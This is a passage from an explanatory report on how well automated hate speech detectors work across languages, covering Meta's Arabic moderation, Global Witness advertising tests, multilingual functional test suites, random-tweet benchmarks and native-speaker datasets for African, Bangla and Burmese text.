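BSR found no intentional bias but several cases of unintentional bias. It did not calculate false-flagging or miss rates, and it did not publish the underlying figures because it considered Meta's data too unreliable for detailed disclosure. Wrong removals per user can be higher in one language just because its speakers post more about the conflict. The finding is therefore good evidence that Arabic speakers had more harmless posts removed, but weaker evidence that the Arabic classifier was inaccurate.

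### Which reviewers saw Arabic posts

BSR suspected that Meta's systems were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. Arabic has many dialects, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different one. A reviewer in Morocco, for instance, could miss a Palestinian idiom or a reference to a local event. Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew posts were likely to understand the language and the context.

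BSR also thought the Arabic classifier had probably learned reviewers' mistakes from its training data. But for May 2021, BSR listed the misrouting and the classifier's errors only as possible causes that Meta should investigate.

BSR recommended sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region. In its final update on BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that it had introduced such a system in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. The system tries to detect a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it. Meta expected fewer errors but gave no figures.

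Meta had a Hebrew classifier by September 2023. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, welcomed it and asked for data on its accuracy. In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the classifier to work properly, according to an excerpt quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Complaints about over-enforcement also continued after war broke out that month. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented a pattern of wrongful removals of peaceful posts in support of Palestine and partly blamed overreliance on automated tools.

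BSR also recommended that Meta measure how much hate speech targets each group. Meta declined, saying other work took priority. Without those figures, no one, including Meta, can tell whether the company misses more antisemitic or more anti-Arab posts.

### Advertisements in Burmese and Amharic

In March 2022 Global Witness (2022), a campaign group based in London, submitted eight Burmese-language advertisements to Facebook containing real hate speech against the Rohingya. Some called directly for killings. The wording came from a UN report, according to The Diplomat. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Facebook later told the Associated Press that it had invested in Burmese language technology and built a team of Burmese speakers. Global Witness replied that the advertisements had been approved despite those improvements.

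Three months later Global Witness ran a similar test in Amharic with Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. They submitted 12 of the worst posts that Mekonnen had collected from Facebook, four each against the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. Facebook approved all 12.

The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. If a system had a one-in-three chance of catching each advertisement, independently of the others, it would miss all eight Burmese ones only about 4% of the time. With a one-in-four chance, it would miss all 12 Amharic ones about 3% of the time. The campaigners had also chosen extreme examples, which should have been easier to catch than hints or coded insults.

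The tests are less clear evidence of how Facebook handles ordinary posts. Facebook checks an advertisement's text, images and targeting before it runs, whereas an ordinary post usually appears at once and a classifier or a user may flag it later. The check on advertisements may also use different models or thresholds. Global Witness withdrew the advertisements, so users could not report them and Facebook could not catch them later.

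The Amharic test provides some direct evidence of this difference. Global Witness found that all 12 texts had first appeared as ordinary posts, and that Facebook had removed most of them after people reported them. Its advertising check let all 12 through. Facebook could have compared new advertisements with text it had already removed, which would not have required a model that understood Amharic.

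The two tests also cannot show that Facebook did worse in Burmese and Amharic than in English. Neither included equivalent English advertisements, so a general weakness in how Facebook checked advertisements could have produced the same results. Neither included harmless advertisements, such as one that quoted a slur to condemn it, so the tests don't measure how often Facebook wrongly flags harmless advertisements.

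## Functional test suites in many languages, 2021 to 2026

A functional test suite is a set of short written cases, each testing one ability, such as telling an insult from a complaint about the insult. Such suites can help measure false flags and compare languages, which the Global Witness tests could not do. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers built five related suites that cover 17 languages and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Many of the systems they tested flagged people who were objecting to hate. Other errors depended on the language. One classifier flagged most positive statements about protected groups in Hindi, and a different set of classifiers missed 94% of the hateful cases in Tamil.

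### Building a suite

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built the first of these suites, *HateCheck*, in English. They chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and holding 21 interviews with staff of non-profits that deal with online hate in the UK, the US and Germany. Eighteen of the abilities concern kinds of hate speech, such as threats, and 11 concern harmless text that resembles hate speech.

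Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which a program fills in with the name of each protected group. The sentences are otherwise identical, so the results can show whether a detector protects some groups better than others. Several people check that each case is clearly hateful or clearly harmless. For HateCheck, at least four of five checkers agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases.

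The harmless cases make the test difficult. With immigrants as the group, the template above gives "I hate immigrants", and a harmless counterpart is "Saying that you hate immigrants shows how misguided you are." Both sentences contain "hate" and "immigrants", so a classifier that reacts to those words gets every hateful case right and every harmless case wrong. A classifier that flags nothing does the reverse. To get both kinds right, a system has to recognize that the second writer is objecting to hate.

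The tests for slurs also pair hateful cases, such as "You are just a [slur] to me", with harmless ones in which members of the targeted group use the same word about themselves. Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers they had trained and two commercial services. The four systems wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of these reclaimed slurs as hateful, which fits the 2019 findings on the n-word form.

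### False flags in Hindi, missed hate in Tamil

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), commissioned by Google's Jigsaw, extended the method to ten more languages. The suite has 36,582 cases covering 34 abilities. It tests 27 of them in each language except Mandarin, where it tests 25. Some abilities apply to only one language, such as recognizing Arabic written in the Latin letters and numerals people use in chats.

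Native speakers adapted the English cases and did not have to translate them literally. They also had to split some slots for group names into several, because a group's name can change form with its role in the sentence. In German, "the Jew" is "der Jude" as a subject but "den Juden" as a direct object. Three native speakers then checked each case. These checkers disagreed with the intended labels more often than the English checkers had, but language experts concluded that most of them had not followed the instructions, so the team kept every case.

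To try out the suite, the team built a classifier called XTC. They took a model trained on tweets in more than 30 languages and trained it further on labelled posts in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On ordinary test posts, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes) was 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese. On the suite, it was about 69 in all three. The table gives the percentage of cases that XTC classified correctly for four of the abilities in six of the languages.

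| Language | Hate with a slur | Positive statement about a group | Denial, such as "I don't hate [group]" | Objection to hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76.9% | 47.6% | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| French | 73.8% | 56.0% | 27.9% | 18.6% |
| Hindi | 64.4% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Italian | 52.1% | 81.4% | 33.6% | 31.7% |
| Mandarin | 70.7% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Polish | 51.1% | 73.8% | 35.0% | 44.9% |

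In all six languages, XTC flagged most of the denials and objections. In Hindi and Arabic, it also flagged more than half of the positive statements about protected groups. In Polish and Italian, it flagged fewer of these statements but missed nearly half of the hate containing slurs. Its detection rate for hate containing slurs was lowest in Spanish, at 43.3%, although Spanish was one of its three training languages. Its errors also varied by target. In French, its macro F1 was 70.9 on cases about women and 56.4 on the same sentences when they were about gay people.

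Röttger and colleagues suggested that a classifier's abilities carry over better between related languages, which would explain the poor results in Hindi and Arabic. Mandarin does not fit this explanation, because XTC had its highest overall score in Mandarin without any labelled Mandarin posts. The team attributed this to the base model having seen more text in Mandarin than in Hindi or Arabic.

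A year later, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the English and multilingual suites. The prompt defined hate speech and asked for a yes or no. The table compares GPT-3.5's F1 scores with XTC's.

| Language | XTC, hateful | XTC, harmless | ChatGPT, hateful | ChatGPT, harmless |
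|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Not tested | Not tested | 99.7 | 78.6 |
| Arabic | 79.1 | 39.8 | 93.3 | 49.9 |
| Hindi | 78.5 | 37.7 | 96.3 | 38.3 |
| Italian | 81.5 | 57.8 | 98.2 | 69.2 |
| Mandarin | 81.8 | 61.1 | 97.7 | 67.7 |
| Polish | 76.1 | 56.4 | 95.7 | 67.2 |
| Portuguese | 83.5 | 53.4 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

Both systems did almost as well on hateful cases in Hindi as in the other languages but much worse on harmless ones, so the Hindi gap on this suite was mostly due to harmless text being flagged as hateful. ChatGPT correctly classified 59.6% of objections to hate as harmless in English but only 4.1% in Hindi. It did better on reclaimed slurs in English, getting 75.3% right. It also failed to label 3.5% of the Arabic cases and sometimes replied that it was an English language model and could not judge text in other languages.

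Tamil shows the opposite problem. Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) built *SGHateCheck*, a suite of 21,152 test cases in Singlish, Malay, Tamil and Mandarin. They drafted many templates with ChatGPT and Google Translate, and native speakers corrected or rewrote the drafts. For Mandarin, they started from the existing multilingual suite. They then trained two versions of each of five open models, one on labelled posts in English alone and one on labelled posts in English, Mandarin and Malay. The table gives averages for the five models.

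| Language | Hate missed, English training | Hate missed, three-language training | Harmless cases flagged, English training | Harmless cases flagged, three-language training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 72.3% | 54.5% | 4.8% | 15.8% |
| Malay | 91.3% | 49.8% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| Mandarin | 94.0% | 36.4% | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Tamil | 99.2% | 94.2% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With labelled posts in Malay and Mandarin, the models missed much less hate in those languages but wrongly flagged many more non-hateful cases. The posts hardly helped in Tamil, for which the models had no labelled data. One of the five models, SEA-LION, had been trained on Southeast Asian text that included Tamil, yet it caught none of the hateful Tamil cases. It was also the weakest of the five on ordinary test posts, so language was not the only reason it failed.

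XTC had no labelled posts in Hindi either, and it flagged too much. A platform therefore cannot assume that a classifier will err in a particular direction in a new language.

Singlish was not much harder than standard English. With the three-language training, the average macro F1 was 0.507 on the Singlish cases and 0.535 on HateCheck. Ng and colleagues also report a much larger gap for positive statements about protected groups, 0.486 against 0.799, but this is probably an artefact of the measure. Every case in that test is harmless, so a single false flag gives the hateful class an F1 of zero and puts the macro average below 0.5. The models classified about 95% of these Singlish statements correctly.

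### Hindi in two scripts

Hindi speakers write in Devanagari or Latin script and often mix in English. Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) built *HateCheckHIn* to test whether detectors can recognize hate speech written in these ways. It has 4,754 cases in Devanagari Hindi for 28 of the abilities HateCheck tests, and 1,130 cases for six new tests of mixed writing. Unlike the other suites, it uses a UN definition of hate speech, which also covers "pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person's identity.

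The team tested Perspective and two classifiers they had trained on different collections of Hindi posts. They counted a Perspective toxicity score above 0.5 as a flag. The table gives the share of hateful cases each system caught.

| Form of writing | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hindi in Devanagari | 69.1% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% | 59.0% | 25.5% |
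| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0.0% | 58.8% | 9.4% |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 32.5% | 34.4% | 19.4% |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6% | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| English and Hindi, Hindi part in Devanagari | 49.3% | 46.7% | 66.0% |
| English and Hindi, all in Latin letters | 5.0% | 65.0% | 46.3% |
| All six mixed tests | 14.0% | 45.0% | 30.4% |

The first classifier caught none of the 310 cases in Latin letters, such as "Mujhe [group] se nafrat hai" (I hate [group]). Facebook had a similar problem with Zawgyi and Unicode. The failure is avoidable, since the second classifier started from the same base model and did better, probably because of its training posts.

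All 1,130 mixed cases are hateful, so the six tests measure missed hate in mixed writing but not false flags. A detector that flagged every post mixing Hindi and English would get a perfect score on them. The Perspective figures date from December 2021. The service now supports Hinglish, so it might do better today.

### The weakest language in Southeast Asia

The newest suite, *SEAHateCheck* by Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators worked from a shared set of 655 English templates, using drafts by large language models. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 cases. The team kept the 13,579 cases where all three agreed with the intended label and none reported a problem, such as unnatural wording.

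The abstract lists Tagalog as the language with the lowest accuracy, but the introduction lists Vietnamese. The F1 scores of the 12 models before further training show which is correct.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3B | 67.4 | 62.8 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 8B | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| SEA-LION | 72.1 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
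| SeaLLM | 70.3 | 56.9 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| Pangea | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen | 73.9 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Seagem | 78.8 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Average | 74.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 |

Tagalog was the weakest language on average and for eight of the 12 models. Thai was the weakest for the other four, which were also the four best models overall. Vietnamese was the strongest for ten models, which contradicts the introduction's claim that tones make the language difficult. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

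Ng and colleagues attribute the low Tagalog scores partly to a lack of training data. That clearly applies to Pangea, whose developers did not include Tagalog among its languages. Ng and colleagues also mention code-switching between Tagalog and English, but this can explain little of the low scores, because they asked for translations that kept mostly to one language.

The team then trained the first nine models in the table on labelled social media posts. Tagalog scores rose for eight of the nine, by as much as 16 points for SEA-LION. Indonesian scores fell for six, including a 10-point drop for Ministral. Only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with half of the Tagalog ones, and the team suspects this imbalance caused the decline. Objections to hate remained the hardest cases. Training improved results on them in several languages, but many models still classified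 fewer than half correctly.

### Tests that do not translate

HateCheck has a test for reclaimed slurs and another for harmless words that look the same as a slur. Multilingual HateCheck dropped both because most of its languages had no direct equivalents, and the two Southeast Asian suites also left them out. A test for harmless lookalikes could have revealed the problem before Facebook's software removed Burmese posts about chickpeas. If a suite has no test for reclaimed slurs, a system can score well on it while flagging friendly talk among members of a minority.

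HateCheckHIn kept the test for reclaimed slurs, and Perspective got all 60 cases right. But the example Das and colleagues give is a sentence about Adivasis fighting for their rights. "Adivasi" is a common name for India's indigenous peoples and not obviously a slur, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Perspective could handle reclaimed slurs in Hindi.

Other tests could be translated, but their meaning changed. Malay has no direct equivalent of "f*ck", so the translators of SGHateCheck turned "You should f*ck off forever" into a sentence that means roughly "die forever". The Malay version is closer to a death wish than to an insult, and may be easier for a detector to classify. Röttger and colleagues warn that results for different languages in their suite are not strictly comparable, because translation can change the tests in this way.

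### Sentences that nobody posted

Templates produce many cases from few sentences. In SEAHateCheck, 20 templates for strong negative emotions become 480 cases in Indonesian. A model that misreads one template can fail all 24 cases built from it, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 480 unrelated sentences. Templates also have to make sense for every target group, so Ng and colleagues acknowledge that SGHateCheck fails to represent some specific forms of hate, such as ways of demeaning a transgender person.

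The cases are also short, averaging 8.5 words in Multilingual HateCheck, and come without context. The suites therefore cannot include insults that depend on the previous comment or threats that depend on who is writing. Min Aung Hlaing's remark about an "unfinished job", for example, would be meaningless as a test case.

To get more natural sentences, SEAHateCheck used a language model to write 19,802 further cases in the style of the checked ones. Native speakers examined 400 of them, and only 72% met all the criteria. Some no longer tested the intended ability. The generated cases therefore add variety, but their labels are less reliable.

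The mix of cases is also unrealistic. About 70% of the cases in Multilingual HateCheck are hateful, compared with at most 3% of tweets. If a detector caught 80% of hateful posts and flagged 20% of harmless ones, 90% of its flags would be correct on the suite but only 11% on tweets. This is one reason why scores on real posts can be far lower.

All five teams published their cases, so anyone can rerun the suites, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* did in 2026 with five systems. But developers who train models on web text may have included the cases. When Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) deliberately trained a model on HateCheck cases in *Checking HateCheck*, its performance on ordinary hate speech data fell, and they concluded that it had adapted too closely to the suite. A high score from a model trained on the cases may therefore be a poor measure of how it handles new posts.

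SEAHateCheck used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft its Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese translations, then tested o3 and a Gemini model, which come from the same two companies. The wording may have been unusually easy for those models.

### Groups and languages without tests

The protected groups differ between suites and countries. HateCheckHIn includes Dalits and lower castes. SEAHateCheck has cases about people living with HIV for the Philippines and Vietnam, and about vulnerable workers for Thailand, but none about disabled people for Indonesia. These differences make the cases more relevant locally but the scores harder to compare. Since XTC's scores in French varied by more than 14 points between target groups, the choice of groups alone could shift a language's average.

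Local experts proposed the groups covered by SEAHateCheck, using national laws as a guide. Ng and colleagues consider this a major limitation because laws lag behind in recognizing the groups that are vulnerable today. The method would be especially risky in Myanmar, where the state has denied citizenship to most Rohingya. A test suite that followed the law there could leave out the people who most need protection.

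None of the five suites covers Burmese, Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya or Hebrew. The Arabic cases in Multilingual HateCheck are in Egyptian Arabic, so they do not test how well a detector works on posts in Palestinian Arabic. None of the suites has a separate set of cases in African American English.

Besides translated templates, a Burmese suite would need harmless words that contain the slur "kalar", posts objecting to it, and attacks on the Rohingya that call them "Bengali". It would also need each sentence in both Unicode and Zawgyi, much as HateCheckHIn tests Hindi in two scripts. Native speakers could write several hundred such cases without any platform's data, but they would need access to the platform's detector to run them.

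## Real posts and native-speaker data, 2022 to 2026

Detectors that do well on test suites do far worse on ordinary posts, mainly because hate is rare there. *HateDay*, released in 2024 and revised in 2025, measured the drop on 240,000 random tweets. Detectors scored lower on non-European languages, but part of that gap comes from differences in how rare hate was in each sample. Detection improved most where researchers paid native speakers to label posts, but the improved detectors still need human reviewers.

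### One day of tweets

*HateDay* started with nearly all the tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. It sampled 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mostly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, which many platforms' rules do not. Political attacks made up 66% of the hate in the German sample and none of it in the Arabic one.

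The team used average precision to compare popular public classifiers, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and two small prompted models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each hateful post when posts are ranked from most to least suspicious. If the only two hateful posts rank first and fourth, precision is 100% at the first (one of one) and 50% at the fourth (two of four), so average precision is 75%. In a large sample, a random ranking scores about the same as the share of posts that are hateful.

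Across all systems and samples, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on the HateCheck suites. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on the tweets but about 70% on the suites, where most cases are hateful.

The table gives the best result for each language with its 95% margin of error. The last column shows Perspective's results on the suites, which do not cover Indonesian or Turkish.

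| Language | Best system, random tweets | Perspective, HateCheck suites |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% ± 6.0 | 96.9% |
| Spanish | 34.1% ± 6.2 | 96.0% |
| German | 19.3% ± 5.0 | 96.0% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% ± 6.9 | 94.6% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% ± 5.9 | Not covered |
| Arabic | 10.2% ± 5.6 | 89.6% |
| English | 10.1% ± 3.5 | 95.1% |
| Turkish | 6.5% ± 3.8 | Not covered |

Perspective was the best system in every language except German. The prompted models did worse than the best classifier in most samples, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The team asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allowed only four possible scores, so the models could not rank tweets finely. Both models were also small, even for 2024.

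### Why rare hate lowers precision

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, a detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 560 of the 700 hateful posts in every 100,000, along with 1,986 of the other 99,300. Only 22% of its 2,546 flags would be correct.

Offensive tweets made the problem worse. They outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best system ranked as most hateful in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Many of the neutral tweets near the top of the rankings mentioned hate without endorsing it. For example, one user asked whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist.

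### How much of the gap is about language

The best systems averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Average precision rises with the share of hateful posts, so not all of this difference is a language gap. The third column shows how strong this effect can be. It gives the precision of the imaginary detector above in the four countries, with the same error rates in each.

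| Country | Hateful tweets | Imaginary detector, precision | Perspective, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 41% | 42.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 17% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 11% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 7% | 9.1% |

The last two columns use different measures but follow much the same pattern. Even if Perspective recognized hate equally well in all four countries, it could still have scored more than three times as high in India as in the United States. The share for India is uncertain, since the paper also reports 430 hateful tweets there, which would be 2.2%. The best score for Nigeria, 30.9%, was much higher than Perspective's, but it came from a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets.

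The English result is another reason for doubt, because English has more labelled data than any other language yet scored no higher than Arabic or Indonesian. French and Spanish account for most of the European lead. Across the 12 samples, *HateDay* found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. It did find a strong correlation (0.76) between performance and how closely the groups covered in academic datasets matched the groups attacked in real tweets. A poor match may explain part of the low English score, since political hate was common in the English tweets but rare in the datasets. However, the correlation does not adjust for how common hate was in each sample.

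Two other measures depend much less on how rare hate is. On the HateCheck suites, where the mix of cases is similar in each language, Perspective scored 89.6% in Arabic and at least 94.6% in the European languages. The other measure is the share of hateful tweets that moderators would find by reading the most suspicious 10% of all tweets. It was between 70% and 90% for most samples but only 40% for Turkish, which Perspective does not officially support. The gap for Arabic and Turkish seems real, but the evidence for Indonesian is weak. The size of the gap is uncertain because each sample contained at most a few hundred hateful tweets.

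### Nigerian tweets and the reviewers they would need

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) built the Nigerian classifier in *NaijaHate*. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria, 77% of them in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin and about 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. Four Nigerians from different ethnic groups labelled 35,976 of them. About 30,000 of the labelled tweets were a random sample for testing, and only 0.16% of that sample, roughly 48 tweets, was hateful.

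To find training examples, the team first searched tweets for 89 terms associated with hate and 45 names of frequently attacked groups, and labelled 1,607 of the results. They then used active learning, in which a model trained on these tweets flagged others as likely to be hateful, people labelled 100 of them, and the team retrained the model. They repeated this 25 times.

Of the hateful tweets found by keyword search, 7.5% contained none of the search terms, compared with 72.5% of those found by active learning and 94% of those in the random sample. A word list made up of these terms would therefore have missed nearly all the hate on Nigerian Twitter.

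| System | Average precision, random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on US posts | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 3.1% |
| Perspective | 4.3% |
| English base model trained on the Nigerian labels | 29.7% |
| Best classifier | 34% |

The classifier trained on US posts scored 84.2% on test posts from its own dataset. It failed on Nigerian tweets even though most are in English, so plenty of data in a language does not guarantee good detection in all its varieties.

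Even the best classifier was not accurate enough to remove posts by itself. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators who read the top 1% of its ranking, about 10,000 tweets a day, would find up to 60% of the hate. At 0.16% prevalence, about one in ten of those tweets would be hateful. Reading them would take about ten moderators if each judged 1,000 items a day, as former Facebook reviewers said they often had to.

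The *HateDay* estimates are less encouraging. In most samples, reading the top 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate, and finding more than 80% would require reading at least 10% of all tweets. Ten percent is 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At the same pace, the English tweets would require about 5,100 moderators. Platforms may need fewer moderators because they also have user reports, account histories and private models.

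### Borrowing from other languages

A team without labelled posts in one language can train a classifier on another language and hope that it transfers. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested this in *When Does Hate Transfer?* by training a separate copy of Llama 3 on labelled posts in each of 14 languages and testing every copy on all 14.

Training on English was a mediocre substitute for training on the target language. The model trained on English had an F1 score of 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while models trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90. Transfer worked much better between some other languages. The model trained on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi and 79 in Bengali, the same as the models trained on those languages. In Persian, the Arabic and Indonesian models did better than the Persian one, perhaps because the team had only about 2,000 Persian training posts.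 Linguistic similarity predicted transfer better than any other factor the team measured.

They also tried combining training data, either from all 14 languages or only from groups of languages that had transferred well to one another.

| Test language | Own language only | All 14 languages | Group of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
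| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Combining everything helped languages with plenty of data and badly hurt several with less. The groups helped or made no difference in all 14 languages. The average gain was 2.9 points based on the figures for each language, though the paper's text gives 5.62. This gain may be overstated because Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups using scores on the same test posts. About half of those posts were hateful, so all the scores would be lower on a random sample of tweets.

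### Translating posts or training data

A platform can translate each new post into English and check it with an English detector, but this fails if the translation loses the hateful meaning, as when Facebook translated a Burmese call to kill Muslims as a remark about a rainbow. Researchers can also translate labelled posts and train a detector on the results, but this can fill the training data with sentences that nobody would write.

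Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) warn in *AfroXLMR-Social* that machine translation tools are not mature enough to produce good training text for low-resource African languages.

Human translators can avoid some of these problems. *BIDWESH* (Fayaz, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) covers Bangla (Bengali) dialects that existing datasets had left out. Six native speakers translated 3,061 standard Bangla comments into the dialects of Barishal, Noakhali and Chittagong, producing 9,183 comments, about half of them hateful. The definition of hate is broad, and more than half of the hateful comments are labelled only as slander, much of which would count as offensive language rather than hate speech elsewhere.

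Fayaz and colleagues did not test a detector, so the dataset does not yet show whether detectors make more errors on Bangla dialects. It would suit such a test because each comment exists in four versions with the same meaning. If a detector flagged the Noakhali version of a harmless comment but not the standard one, dialect would be the likely reason. The comments are translations, though, and the team removed emojis and English fragments that real users might include.

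### Labels from native speakers

For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) recruited and trained native speakers to label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. They could not use the usual crowdsourcing sites because too few workers there speak these languages. They found tweets mainly through keywords, some of which came from the followers of social media influencers. Keywords could mislead, since a word like "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

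Agreement between labellers ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Political attacks again counted as hate and made up about three quarters of the hateful tweets in Tigrinya.

The team then trained one classifier on all 15 languages, starting from a base model specialized in African languages. They compared it with several prompted models, and GPT-4o was the best of these. The paper's headline averages are 78.2 for the classifier, about 71 for GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in the prompt, and about 62 for GPT-4o without examples. Separate results for each class show a smaller gap between the classifier and GPT-4o. In the table, the overall score is the average F1 for the three classes, and the GPT-4o scores are from prompts with 20 examples.

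| Language | Overall, classifier | Overall, GPT-4o | Hate, classifier | Hate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Amharic | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Hausa | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Igbo | 88.3 | 76.9 | 91.2 | 75.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 77.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 79.1 | 75.9 | 68.7 | 61.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 63.7 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
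| Oromo | 69.9 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Somali | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| Tigrinya | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Twi | 63.7 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| Xhosa | 81.6 | 57.7 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Yoruba | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Zulu | 84.3 | 70.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Average | 74.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 62.1 |

The classifier detected hate better than GPT-4o in ten of the 15 languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, which Facebook had struggled to moderate during the war in Ethiopia. GPT-4o was much better in Yoruba, where the team had found only 150 hateful tweets and reserved at least 100 for testing, leaving at most 50 for training. A prompted model is therefore a reasonable choice until a team has collected enough hateful examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might close more of the gap.

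Training on all the languages together usually helped in AfriHate, but it had hurt performance in several languages in the 14-language study. A likely reason is that AfriHate used the same three labels in every language, while the other study combined datasets that different teams had built with different rules. AfriHate advises against using models trained on its data to remove posts automatically, and recommends that native or near-native speakers check the results.

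Training on unlabelled text can also help. Belay and colleagues further trained a similar base model on 3.6 million sentences from Twitter and news sites in 14 African languages, then trained it on the AfriHate labels. The average score rose from 65.2 to 69.8. More than a third of the total gain came from Yoruba, where the score rose from 53.4 to 77.9. Scores fell slightly in three languages.

### A Burmese dataset

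Before Myanmar's 2020 election, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues worked with eight Burmese speakers who followed the country's politics (*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, 2022). These "context experts" helped choose search terms and Facebook pages, write the labelling rules and examine the classifier's mistakes. Lawyers in Yangon reviewed the rules.

A search for 158 hateful terms on public pages and groups returned 43,996 posts. Many were duplicates, and 5,646 remained after cleaning. Even among these search results, experts labelled only about 225 posts, or one in 25, as hateful.

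The experts worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements after each batch of 100 posts. Agreement rose from 69% in the first batch to 93% in the fourth, while the share of judgements that called a post hateful fell from 36% to 5%. Two people labelling posts at random at those rates would have agreed about 54% of the time in the first batch and 90% in the fourth. The discussions may have made the experts more cautious without making them much more consistent.

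The team converted Zawgyi text to Unicode, split it into words and trained three simple classifiers. The best had an F1 score of 0.69. Another scored 0.49, about what a classifier would get by flagging nothing, because the score also counts harmless posts labeled correctly. Oversampling, which repeats the rare hateful posts so that the classifier trains on more of them, raised the best score to 0.92. All three classifiers improved sharply with oversampling, but if copies of the same post ended up in both the training and test data, they could have recognized posts they had already seen. The 0.69 score is therefore the safer estimate.

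Like a word list, the classifier flagged harmless posts that contained hateful terms and missed hateful posts without them. Nkemelu and colleagues published their rules and word list, but Facebook's terms did not allow them to share the labelled posts, so another team would have to label Burmese posts from scratch.

### Models as labellers

Training data would be much cheaper if language models could label posts as well as native speakers. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. The models labeled each comment as "not hateful" or as one of five kinds of harmful content, such as violence or propaganda. Three graduate students had set the correct labels by majority vote.

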